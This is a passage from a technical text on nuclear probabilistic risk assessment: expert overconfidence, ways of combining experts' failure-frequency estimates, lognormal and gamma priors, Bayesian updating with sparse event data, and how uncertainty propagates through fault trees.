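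Overconfidence is also common where experts have much better data. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with more precise later ones. If the errors had followed a normal distribution, about 5% of the later values would have been more than two standard errors from the old ones, but 15% to 30% were. About 5% were more than four standard errors away, some 700 times as many as a normal distribution implies. United Nations population projections and US energy projections did worse.

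Shlyakhter's explanation is that researchers misjudge their own standard errors by varying amounts. Averaging over bell curves of different widths produces a tail that falls exponentially, much more slowly than the tail of a single bell curve. Shlyakhter recommends widening stated uncertainties by safety factors based on past errors, and applies the idea to lognormal inputs in an estimate of cancer risk from contaminated soil.

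That proposal works for percentiles, which Shlyakhter reports, but not always for means. An exponential tail on a logarithmic scale is a power-law tail on the ordinary scale. With the value Shlyakhter fitted to physical measurements, the index of the power law is 1 / sigma. For a stated error factor of 10, the index is 0.71, so the mean is infinite. The mean is finite only for stated error factors below about 5.

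By the early 1980s, nuclear analysts were arguing about how much to broaden published ranges. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, suggested ways to derive general failure-rate distributions from the literature as a starting point for plant-specific estimates. Several risk assessments then broadened the ranges from Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* to compensate for expert bias. Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, objected that the popular procedure broadened them too much. Martz estimated how much broadening was justified using a statistical model of the variation between experts. In one case, the popular procedure gave a distribution more than 100 times as broad as the model's.

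In another case, Martz found that analysts could justify raising a parameter, alpha, from 5% to at most 12%, while the popular procedure used 20%. If alpha is the probability beyond each end of the published range, raising it to 12% increases a stated error factor of 10 to 25, and raising it to 20% increases the factor to 90. The engineer's mean would be 0.0068 per year with Martz's limit and 0.042 with the popular value. Apostolakis returned to the question the following year in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis* (1985).

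The NRC's staff tried the correction on their panel's answers and decided against applying it to every range. In one test, on breaks wider than 3 inches in pressurized-water reactors, the group's mean was about 1 in 80,000 per year before any correction. When the staff read every 90% range as a 50% range, six of the nine individual means rose above 1 in 1,000 per year, and three of those rose above 1 in 100. No break of that size had ever occurred, and those specialists had given no reason to expect such high frequencies.

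The staff settled on a milder rule. They calculated the geometric mean of the panel's error factors (the nth root of the product of n values) and raised any lower error factor to that level. This at most doubled the group means. The rule avoids the need to choose a coverage figure, but it corrects the specialists only against one another, so if the whole panel was overconfident, most of the error remains.

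### Combining several experts

The panel's specialists largely agreed on which pipes and kinds of damage mattered most, but their frequency estimates differed by up to several orders of magnitude. The NRC's staff calculated a distribution for each specialist and combined them in three ways.

They calculated the geometric mean of the specialists' medians, then of their means, then of their 95th percentiles, each time taking the nth root of the product. They calculated the arithmetic mean by adding the figures and dividing by n. They formed a mixture by averaging the distributions themselves, which is equivalent to picking one specialist at random and drawing a value from that person's distribution. The mean of a mixture therefore always equals the arithmetic mean of the individual means.

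The table gives frequencies per year for three sizes of break, before the adjustment for overconfidence:

| Break | Method | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water reactor, over ½ inch | Geometric | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻² |
| | Arithmetic | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻² |
| | Mixture | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻² |
| Boiling-water reactor, over 7 inches | Geometric | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
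| | Arithmetic | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| | Mixture | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pressurized-water reactor, over 31 inches | Geometric | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| | Arithmetic | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| | Mixture | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The method changes the mean by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest breaks and by factors of about 42 and 26 for the larger ones.

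One specialist accounts for most of the gap in the boiling-water case. This person expected corrosion cracking in the large recirculation pipes to lead directly to a large break, and gave a frequency about 100 times higher than the other estimates. For the largest breaks in pressurized-water reactors, the same specialist's median was in line with the panel's, but the range was so wide that the mean was far above most of the others. The arithmetic mean for these breaks therefore depends heavily on the upper tail of this person's lognormal. A second specialist gave unusually high medians.

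The staff chose the geometric mean for their main results because they wanted something close to a consensus. In a 2005 draft, the NRC explained that the one or two highest estimates would dominate the results of the other two methods. The staff also argued that the geometric mean is the standard estimate of the true value if each specialist's estimate is the true value multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm averages zero. This assumes that the panel has no shared bias, which the staff had tried to ensure through training and careful questions. The panel's median estimate usually differed from the geometric mean by less than a factor of two, so a few very low answers had not distorted the result much.

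These arguments are about the centre of expert opinion, but a decision may depend on the expected frequency. Suppose nine of ten experts put an accident at 1 in a million per year and the other puts it at 1 in 1,000. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is about 1 in 10,000 per year, nearly all of it from the tenth expert's estimate. The geometric mean is 2 in a million, which makes sense if that estimate is just an unusually large error. The choice between the two figures should therefore depend on whether the tenth expert knows something that the others missed. The NRC's procedure gave the panel a chance to find out, since the staff presented the specialists' reasons at a final meeting and let everyone revise their answers.

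Operating records provide some support for the geometric mean. Boiling-water reactors had breaks over half an inch at a rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. After the adjustment for overconfidence, the geometric method gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the arithmetic method 1.4 × 10⁻³. For pressurized-water reactors, the recorded rate was 3.6 × 10⁻³, while the geometric method gives 7.3 × 10⁻³ and the arithmetic method 1.0 × 10⁻². However, the two methods nearly agree for these breaks, and the records contain no breaks of the kinds for which they differ by a factor of 26 or 42.

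A geometric mean also doesn't show how much the experts disagree, so the staff published a 95% confidence interval around each result. Even the upper limit can be well below the arithmetic mean. For breaks over 7 inches in boiling-water reactors, the upper limit for the mean is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, less than a quarter of the arithmetic mean. The NRC did not recommend one set of estimates for every purpose, and its staff considered the results of all the methods when they chose a break size for a proposed safety rule.

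### Values that cannot occur

A lognormal has no upper limit, so when it is used for a probability, the mean can depend heavily on how the analyst treats values above 100%. Suppose an expert puts the probability of an accident at 1%, with an error factor of 100. The 95th percentile is then 100%, and 5% of the distribution lies above it. The mean is 50% if the analyst keeps these impossible values, 11% if they are set to 100%, and 6.6% if they are discarded and the rest is rescaled.

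In the original distribution, values below 1 contribute only 6.2 percentage points to the mean. Values above 1 have 5% of the probability, so setting them to 1 adds 5 points and gives a mean of 11.2%. It also implies a 5% chance that the accident is certain to happen. Discarding them instead gives a mean of 6.2/0.95, or about 6.5%, but lowers the expert's 95th percentile from 100% to 38% and the median from 1% to 0.84%.

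The analyst can also choose a curve that stays between 0 and 1. The logistic-normal introduced earlier is one option. Another is the beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve that analysts often use for failure probabilities. The table compares them with the lognormal when both have the expert's median of 1% and 5th percentile of 0.01%:

| Prior | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, values above 1 kept | 100% | 50% |
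| Lognormal, values above 1 set to 1 | 100% | 11% |
| Logistic-normal | 50% | 8.4% |
| Lognormal, values above 1 discarded | 38% | 6.6% |
| Beta | 8% | 2.1% |

The mean of the logistic-normal falls between those of the two repaired lognormals. The beta has a much thinner tail. When it matches the lower half of the expert's range, its 95th percentile is only 8%, so it would misrepresent an expert who really thinks that 50% is possible. The only clearly wrong choice is the lognormal that keeps impossible values, which is what an analyst gets by applying the usual formula for the mean. Before choosing among the others, the analyst should go back to the expert, because someone who says "1%, give or take a factor of 100" may not have noticed that the upper end is 100%.

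The same problem affects corrections based on past errors. Mosleh and Feldman's upper bound of 36 times the estimate exceeds 1 for any estimate above 2.8%. For those estimates, they give only a lower bound.

Kelly and colleagues compared curves of this kind for a pump that fails to start once in 1,000 demands on average. They gave a beta and a logistic-normal the same mean and 95th percentile, but the beta's 99.9th percentile is about 1% and the logistic-normal's is about 3%. They also tried a logistic-Cauchy, which replaces the logistic-normal's bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are far heavier. Its 99.9th percentile is effectively 100%, so keeping a prior between 0 and 1 is not enough to make it reasonable. The logistic-Cauchy also cannot have the same mean as the other two, although Kelly and colleagues say it does. With the parameters they give, about 8% of its probability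 lies above one half, so its mean is at least 4%, or 40 times the intended value.

For a frequency, the analyst needs another limit. The NRC's staff cut off each specialist's distribution at its 99.9th percentile and moved the higher values down to that point. They reasoned that the mean should not depend too heavily on a region the specialists had not described. They also wanted the cut-off well above the 95th percentile, because none of the specialists had given an absolute limit.

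The cut-off lowers the mean by 2% at an error factor of 10, by 27% at 100, and by a factor of 5 at 1,000. Some of the panel's answers reached an error factor of 1,000. At that error factor, moving the cut-off from the 99.9th percentile to the 98th would lower the mean by another factor of 5.5. For the engineer's range, re-read as the 25th to 75th percentiles, a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile lowers the mean from 0.34 to 0.16 per year, which is still about 60 times the uncorrected figure.

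## Updating the prior when few or no events have occurred

A period without accidents shrinks the upper tail of a prior, because a very high accident frequency would probably have produced an accident by then. The mean falls more when those high frequencies contributed more to it. Three accident-free years lower the engineer's mean by 4% if the error factor is 10, and by almost a factor of five if it is 100.

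### Zero events as a cut-off

Let lambda be the true frequency and T the exposure, the time in which events could have occurred. If events arrive at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−lambda T). To update the prior, the analyst multiplies the weight of each frequency by this factor and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

The factor acts as a cut-off near 1/T. Before rescaling, a frequency of one-tenth of 1/T keeps 90% of its weight, a frequency of 1/T keeps 37%, one of three times 1/T keeps 5%, and one of ten times 1/T keeps less than 1 part in 20,000. The data therefore remove the frequencies well above 1/T but give almost no information about those well below it.

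The 5% figure is the basis of the "rule of three" in medical statistics. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that n trials without an event give an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/n. In an early nuclear example, *On the Use of a Bayesian Reasoning in Safety and Reliability Decisions*, Kaplan and Garrick (1979) found that the history of spent fuel shipments by rail made a release frequency of about 1 in 1,000 shipments or more highly unlikely. The rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 after about 3,000 shipments without a release.

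When the whole prior lies below 1/T, an event-free record of length T changes it very little. Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, fitted a prior to the median and 95th percentile in Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* and updated it with 310 US reactor-years without a core melt. The mean fell only from 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The record removes frequencies above roughly 1 in 300 per year, but the prior already gave them almost no weight.

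### How the mean falls with exposure

The table gives the mean frequency per year after various periods with no events, for a prior median of 0.001 per year. The figures come from numerical integration.

| Prior | No data | 3 years | 100 years | 2,102 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error factor 10 | 0.0027 | 0.00255 | 0.0015 | 0.00035 |
| Error factor 100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 | 0.0015 | 0.00017 |

With an error factor of 100, three years without an accident nearly rule out the rates that contribute most to the prior mean, around 2.5 per year. The posterior mean is still 0.0105 per year, about ten times the prior median. The largest contribution now comes from rates around 0.13 per year, or one accident every eight years. At that rate, there is a 68% chance of no accidents in three years. Frequencies above 1 in 30 years have only about 7% of the posterior probability but contribute about 70%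 of the posterior mean.

The mean drops this far even though the prior gives three accident-free years a probability of 95%. In the other 5% of cases at least one accident occurs, and the mean rises to about 0.87 per year. The possible posterior means, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior mean, so the mean has to fall when no accident occurs. An analyst who starts with a very wide prior should therefore expect the estimate to fall steeply in the first few years, even if nothing about the plant has changed.

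The two priors give the same mean after slightly more than 100 years, and the wider prior gives the lower mean after that. A larger error factor spreads probability in both directions. An error factor of 10 puts 5% of the prior below 1 in 10,000 per year, while an error factor of 100 puts 21% there. With little data, the extra probability at high rates raises the mean. A long record without events removes that probability but leaves the extra probability at low rates. After 2,102 years, the posterior median is 0.00025 per year for the narrower prior and 0.000075 for the wider one.

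Widening a prior is cautious only while the record is short. After a long event-free record, an analyst who widened the range "to be safe" will report a lower risk than one who used a narrower range.

### What one event does

If one event occurs in time T, its probability is lambda T × exp(−lambda T), which is highest when lambda equals 1/T. The extra factor of lambda takes weight away from low frequencies and gives it to high ones. The table shows the posterior means per year for the same two priors:

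| Prior | 1 event in 3 years | 1 event in 100 years | 1 event in 2,102 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error factor 10 | 0.015 | 0.0047 | 0.00065 |
| Error factor 100 | 0.16 | 0.0080 | 0.00054 |
| Events divided by years | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.00048 |

With an error factor of 100, one accident in the first three years makes the mean almost 15 times as high as it would be with none. With an error factor of 10, the ratio is 6. Even after 2,102 years, a single accident changes the mean by a factor of 3.2 for the wide prior and 1.8 for the narrow one. Whether a borderline incident counts as an accident can therefore matter more than any refinement of the prior.

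As in the calculation of the tail share, multiplying a lognormal by lambda moves its bell curve to the right by sigma standard deviations. Each event therefore multiplies the mean by exp(sigma²) when the exposure is too short to cut off much of the tail. That factor is 7.1 at an error factor of 10 and about 2,500 at 100. Multiplying the engineer's mean by 2,500 would raise it to over 100 accidents per year, so with a very wide prior, the result is sensible only if the exposure cuts off enough of the tail.

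### The pipe-break example

The table's last column comes from an example in the NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) that estimates how often a small pipe break causes a loss of coolant. The prior, from the *Reactor Safety Study*, is a lognormal with a median of 0.001 per year and an error factor of 10, the same as the engineer's. The record contains no such breaks in 2,102 reactor-years.

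The posterior from the lognormal prior has a mean of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The record is not surprising, since the prior gives it a probability of about 25%. The posterior is not lognormal. Its 95th percentile is 3.9 times the median, while the median is 5.7 times the 5th percentile, because the data have shortened the upper tail but not the lower one.

This posterior has no exact formula. Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, studied the same mathematical object, a lognormal multiplied by an exponential, for use in finance and telecommunications. They approximate it by another lognormal. The analyst first finds the number W that satisfies

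W × exp(W) = T × median × sigma²

The new median is the old one times exp(−W), and the new sigma² is the old one divided by 1 + W. In the pipe example, W is 1.22, which gives a mean of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. This is about 30% too high because the approximation puts back some of the upper tail that the data removed. The approximation becomes more accurate as the exposure grows.

Many analysts avoid the integration by replacing the lognormal with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to lambda^(alpha − 1) × exp(−beta × lambda) and whose mean is alpha / beta. The gamma is a conjugate prior for event counts, meaning that the posterior is also a gamma. After k events in time T, the shape alpha becomes alpha + k and beta becomes beta + T, so the posterior mean is

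(alpha + k) / (beta + T)

A gamma prior with shape alpha and rate beta acts like an earlier record of alpha events in beta years. If no events occur in T years of new observation, and T is much larger than beta, the posterior mean is close to alpha / T. For a given T, it therefore depends almost entirely on the shape.

The usual way to choose the gamma is moment matching, which gives it the same mean and variance as the lognormal. The shape is then 1 / (exp(sigma²) − 1), or 0.164 for the pipe prior, and beta is 61.6 years. The results are very different:

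| Frequency of small pipe breaks, per year | Lognormal | Moment-matched gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 5th percentile | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Prior median | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Prior mean | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Posterior 5th percentile | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Posterior mean | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The gamma's posterior mean is too low by a factor of 4.6. The gamma's 5th percentile corresponds to one break in about 300 billion years, which is implausibly low for a pipe.

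The cause is the variance, which depends on the tail even more than the mean does. The top 5% of the lognormal's values supply 88% of the mean of the squared frequency, which largely determines the variance here. Moment matching therefore fits the gamma to the tail. But the gamma's tail eventually falls exponentially, so the gamma can reach such a large variance without raising the mean only by putting much of its probability near zero. It puts 47% below 1 in 10,000 per year, where the lognormal puts 5%. Once 2,102 years of data have removed the tail, the result depends on the bulk of the distribution, which the matching did not fit.

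The gamma that Kelly and Atwood fitted for digital control equipment had the same problem. Its average shape parameter was 0.24, and the 5th percentile of the fitted rates was about one-thousandth of the value from a lognormal.

### Small shapes in two published analyses

A small shape parameter caused a public dispute in 1979 and 1980. Apostolakis and Mosleh had published a Bayesian estimate of the core melt frequency for US reactors. They summarised the *Reactor Safety Study* and its critics in a function equivalent to one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. For their prior they used the 310 reactor-years of US operation, counting a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant as 0.03 of a core melt. They chose a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.12 and a beta of 120 years. Its mean was 0.001 per year, ten times the mean they had aimed for, so they considered it conservative.

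Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, showed that this prior lowered the estimate. A gamma distribution peaks at (alpha − 1) / beta, so the prior affected the peak as if it were −0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years, which almost cancelled the one core melt in the likelihood. The most likely frequency fell from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, close to the figure in the study that the critics had attacked. According to Martz's table, the 5th percentile of the prior was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year.

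Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980), in *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, agreed that their prior gave very small frequencies more weight than they could justify. They added that the other summaries had moved much less. Their mean was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year against 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for Martz and Easterling, and their 95th percentile was 5 × 10⁻⁴ against 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is a fair reply for anyone who uses the mean. The prior carried little weight next to evidence equivalent to 6,667 reactor-years. In the pipe example, nothing else in the calculation counts as an event, so nothing offsets the effect of the small shape parameter.

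The same difficulty appears in a medical example from Winkler and colleagues. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new agent without a reaction. They first note that supposedly neutral priors give very different estimates in such a case. A uniform prior gives a mean risk of 0.6%, the Jeffreys prior (a common "noninformative" choice, with more weight near 0 and 1) gives 0.3%, and a third common choice gives zero. They recommend stating a real opinion instead, which they call being candid rather than conservative.

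Their illustration shows how hard that can be. They take a mean of 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, and fit a beta distribution with a first parameter of 0.042. After none of the 167 patients has a reaction, the mean risk falls to 0.022%, one-seventh of the old agent's. Yet an agent as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no reaction in so few patients. The fitted prior has a median of about 1 in 700 million, which is not apparent from the two stated judgments, and asking for a median as well would have exposed the problem.

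A cautious figure can also mislead in a later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound, which is deliberately high, as the false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely. It gave a 1.8% probability that Casey had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the posterior mean from a prior based on medical advice.

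### Fitting the gamma by cross-entropy

Kasperek describes a different way to choose the gamma, and the Leibstadt plant intends to use this method for all future updates. The plant previously integrated numerically, with a routine that Ayoub, Ariu and Nusbaumer present as fast and robust in *Improved Bayesian Update Method for Components Failure Rates*. Kasperek objects to numerical methods because the calculations occasionally fail, someone who can program has to maintain the scripts, and users can't see how the result arises.

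The new method minimises the cross-entropy between the two priors. For each possible frequency, the analyst takes minus the logarithm of the gamma's density, then averages over the lognormal. A gamma that gives low density to frequencies the lognormal considers likely gets a high score. Because each frequency counts in proportion to its probability, the bulk of the distribution matters more than the tail. The best shape alpha solves

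ln(alpha) − psi(alpha) = ln(mean) − mean of ln(lambda)

where psi is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For a lognormal the right side is sigma² / 2. In effect, the method matches the mean and the average logarithm, where moment matching uses the mean and the variance.

The equation needs a numerical solution, but Kasperek shows that alpha always lies between 1 / sigma² and 2 / sigma². The plant uses the lower bound, which fits in a spreadsheet cell:

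alpha = 2.71 / (ln EF)², and beta = alpha / mean

The two methods differ most for wide priors. At an error factor of 3, the shape parameter is 2.2 with cross-entropy and 1.8 with moment matching. At an error factor of 10, the values are 0.51 with cross-entropy and 0.164 with moment matching, and at 30 they are 0.23 and 0.014. Kasperek also gives a refined formula for large error factors, where the lower bound is less accurate.

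Kasperek recalculated the plant's whole component database. Mean failure rates fell by 2.5% on average, but the core damage frequency rose by 3.7%, probably because the rates of the most important components rose slightly. One in 20 failure rates fell by more than 60%, and one in 20 rose by more than 45%. On average, the 5th percentiles fell by more than half and the 95th percentiles rose by 14%.

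Another source of this change is that the plant's model often divides one generic component into several parts, so the analyst has to split one prior among them. A gamma prior can be split exactly because independent gammas with the same beta add up to another gamma, but lognormals do not add up to a lognormal. The largest deviations occurred for these split components.

In tests on artificial data, the new method's posterior means were within 10% of those computed numerically for most realistic combinations. With a large error factor and few events, the new method tended to give higher means, unless the exposure was very long. It gave lower means when the record disagreed strongly with the prior mean.

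The pipe example falls into the second group because the prior mean implies 5.6 breaks in 2,102 years and there were none. The lognormal prior gives a posterior mean of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The lower-bound formula gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is about a third too low, and the exact solution for alpha gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is about a quarter too low. Both are much closer than the moment-matched value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁵.

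### Light and heavy tails when failures appear

The shape of 0.51 is almost the same as that of another widely used prior, the constrained noninformative prior. *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994), a report published by the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, describes it for analysts who trust an industry average but little else. Among all distributions with the chosen mean, it is the closest to the Jeffreys prior. For event frequencies it is a gamma with a shape of 0.5, and for failure probabilities it is approximately a beta with a first parameter of 0.5. In the pipe example it would give a posterior mean of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, as the Leibstadt formula does.

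Both priors have a light upper tail, which matters when the record is worse than expected. Kelly and colleagues updated several priors for their pump, which fails to start once in 1,000 demands on average, with different numbers of failures in 50 new demands. The constrained noninformative prior is a beta with parameters 0.498 and 498, so the posterior means follow from a simple formula:

| Failures in 50 demands | Observed fraction | Mean, constrained noninformative prior | Mean, Jeffreys prior |
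|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0046 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.50 |

If a pump fails in 25 of 50 starts, updating this prior gives a failure probability of only about 5%, because the prior counts as almost 500 earlier demands and outweighs the 50 new ones. The prior almost completely rules out a very bad pump, even though its name suggests that it adds little information.

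The posterior responds faster to failures when the prior has heavier tails. The data dominate the posterior from the second failure onwards with the logistic-Cauchy prior, but only after the third with the logistic-normal.

Kelly and colleagues also tested a mixture of two beta distributions, one for a pump in good condition and one for a degraded pump. The degraded state has a prior probability of 1% and a mean failure probability of 0.01. After 10 failures in 50 demands, the mixture gives a posterior mean of 0.0575, which is three times the result from the constrained noninformative prior but still far below the observed fraction of 0.20. By then the analyst is nearly certain that the pump is degraded, so the data in effect update only the beta for a degraded pump, which carries the weight of 150 earlier demands.

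A heavy tail therefore helps the estimate respond to evidence of a high failure rate, even though it makes the mean hard to defend before any data arrive. The mixture's tail comes from an explicit assumption, a 1% chance that the pump is degraded, which an engineer can discuss and correct. However, the mixture requires five parameters.

### Numerical errors in updating software

Two standard programs can give very different answers from the same prior and data. Lin and Johnson (2016) compared them in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*. RISKMAN divides the lognormal into bins and updates the probability of each, while CAFTA uses a moment-matched gamma or beta distribution. In one case, a gas turbine had run for 493 hours without a failure, and its prior had an error factor of 11. The binned method gave a mean of 1.25 × 10⁻³ failures per hour,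 and the gamma gave 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Integrating on a fine grid gives 1.24 × 10⁻³, so the binned result is correct.

Lin and Johnson then ran 27 test cases for a prior with a mean of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an error factor of 10. The table shows four of their cases with no failures, along with the results of accurate integration:

| Hours without failure | Binned lognormal | Moment-matched gamma | Accurate integration |
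|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The gamma's result is too low in every row. The binned method is accurate up to 10⁷ hours, but then its mean stops changing with the data. At 10⁹ hours the mean is exactly the same for zero, one or two failures, because nearly all the probability is already in the lowest bin. The Leibstadt formula gives the correct 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ at 10⁵ hours but is too low by a factor of more than three at 10⁷.

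Errors also occur at the upper end. With two failures in 10 hours, the binned method gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and the gamma gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, while accurate integration gives about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. The binned method loses part of the tail because its bins stop, and the gamma loses part because it falls too fast. However, the accurate figure is not much more trustworthy as an estimate, because its largest contributions come from failure rates more than four standard deviations above the prior median, far beyond what an expert who gave a 90% range had in mind.

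Lin and Johnson recommend that programs warn the user when the data and the prior conflict. One way to check is to calculate the probability, under the prior, of a record at least as extreme as the one observed. Kasperek notes that analysts commonly use a threshold of 5%, although the Leibstadt tests excluded only cases below 0.1%. The pipe-break record has a probability of 25%, well above both thresholds. Under the test prior, the probability of no failures is 0.8% for 10⁷ hours and about 4 in 100 million for 10⁹ hours. With a result that improbable, the analyst should find out why the prior was wrong before updating it by any method.

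## Combining uncertain inputs in a fault tree

Combining uncertain inputs in a fault tree can narrow or widen the uncertainty. The sum of ten independent accident sequences, each with an error factor of 10, has an error factor of about 3. The product of three independent probabilities with that same error factor has an error factor of 54. If two components share one uncertain failure probability with an error factor of 10, the mean probability that both fail is seven times the product of their mean failure probabilities.

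PRA software usually reduces a fault tree to a list of minimal cut sets, each a combination of failures that causes the top event and contains no unnecessary failure. *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Smith and Koonce, 2015) uses an example from an NRC training course in which a plant with two emergency diesel generators loses off-site power. One cut set is the loss of power and the failure of both generators to start. The software multiplies the values within each cut set and adds up the results, so even a large plant model consists mostly of multiplication and addition.

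### Adding inputs at an OR gate

Suppose ten accident sequences each have a median frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and an error factor of 10. Their medians add up to 10⁻⁴ per year and their means to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The second figure is the mean of the total frequency, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even if the inputs depend on one another.

If the ten sequences are independent, the median of their total is a little over 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, about twice the sum of their medians. There is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten is more than five times its median, and a single high value is enough to raise the total.

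Adding medians was once a common error because analysts used to quote their results as medians. The NRC noted in a later comparison that the *Reactor Safety Study* had done so. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, pointed out that analysts cannot add medians across accident sequences to get the probability of a core melt, or across reactors to get the risk to society. Lewis showed that the error is substantial when the uncertainties are large. For lognormals with equal error factors, the sum of the medians is below the mean of the total by the same factor as each median is below its own mean. At an error factor of 30, for example, that factor is 8.5.

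Lewis also noted that combining the probabilities properly reduces the uncertainty. The variances of independent inputs add, so the standard deviation of the sum of n similar inputs grows only as the square root of n, while the mean grows as n. The standard deviation is 2.5 times the mean for one sequence with an error factor of 10, but 0.78 times the mean for the total of ten such sequences. The 95th percentile of the total is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, well below the 10⁻³ that an analyst would get by adding the ten 95th percentiles.

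The reduction in the error factor depends on the inputs being independent. For example, if 100 reactors each have a median core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year and an error factor of 10, the mean for the fleet is 0.027 per year, or one event in about 38 years, whether or not the uncertainties are independent. If they are independent, the fleet total has an error factor of only about 1.5. But if all the reactors have the same unknown frequency, the total is 100 times that frequency and still has an error factor of 10. Its median is then the sum of the medians, 0.01 per year, because percentiles add when all the inputs rise and fall together.

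Smith and Koonce show the same effect with an OR gate that has ten inputs, each with a mean probability of about 0.01. Sampling the inputs independently gives a 90% range of 0.058 to 0.14 for the top event. Using the same sampled value for all ten widens the range to 0.006 to 0.27, but the mean stays near 0.1.

Adding probabilities works only when they are small. *Uncertainty Propagation in Probabilistic Safety Analysis Using Lognormal Distribution* (Boufenar, 2023) explains that the sum, called the rare-event approximation, ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together and so overestimates the top event's probability. Twenty independent cut sets with a probability of 0.05 each add up to 1, but the probability that at least one occurs is 0.64. Boufenar therefore uses the min cut upper bound, which is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each cut set does not occur. The difference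 is negligible for most nuclear accident sequences, but it can matter when a wide lognormal extends to probabilities near 1.

### When one wide input dominates the total

Adding inputs narrows the uncertainty much less if one is far more uncertain than the others. Suppose nine sequences have an error factor of 3, the tenth has an error factor of 100, and all ten have a median of 10⁻⁵ per year. The tenth contributes 10% of the sum of the medians but 82% of the mean of the total, which is 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The top 5% of the tenth sequence's values contribute 88% of its mean. Most of the total mean therefore depends on the upper tail of one input, and better data on the other nine would hardly change it.

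The full distribution of a sum of lognormals has no exact formula. Most analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, though Song and Kim (2022) propose an efficient form of numerical integration in *Theoretical approach for uncertainty quantification in probabilistic safety assessment*. The Fenton-Wilkinson method, a common shortcut, replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. Boufenar warns that this method breaks down when the standard deviations are large.

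*An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* (Choi, 2018) gives an example from a plant model with 24,083 cut sets. The moment-matched lognormal has the right mean core damage frequency, 1.10 × 10⁻⁶ per year, but its error factor is 22.8, compared with 4.5 from simulation. The cause is the same as in the pipe-break example, where matching the variance fitted the gamma to the tail rather than the bulk of the distribution.

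### Multiplying inputs at an AND gate

The product of independent lognormals is also a lognormal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal. The medians multiply, and the sigma² values add. In terms of error factors,

ln(EF of the product) = √(sum of the squares of ln(EF) for each input)

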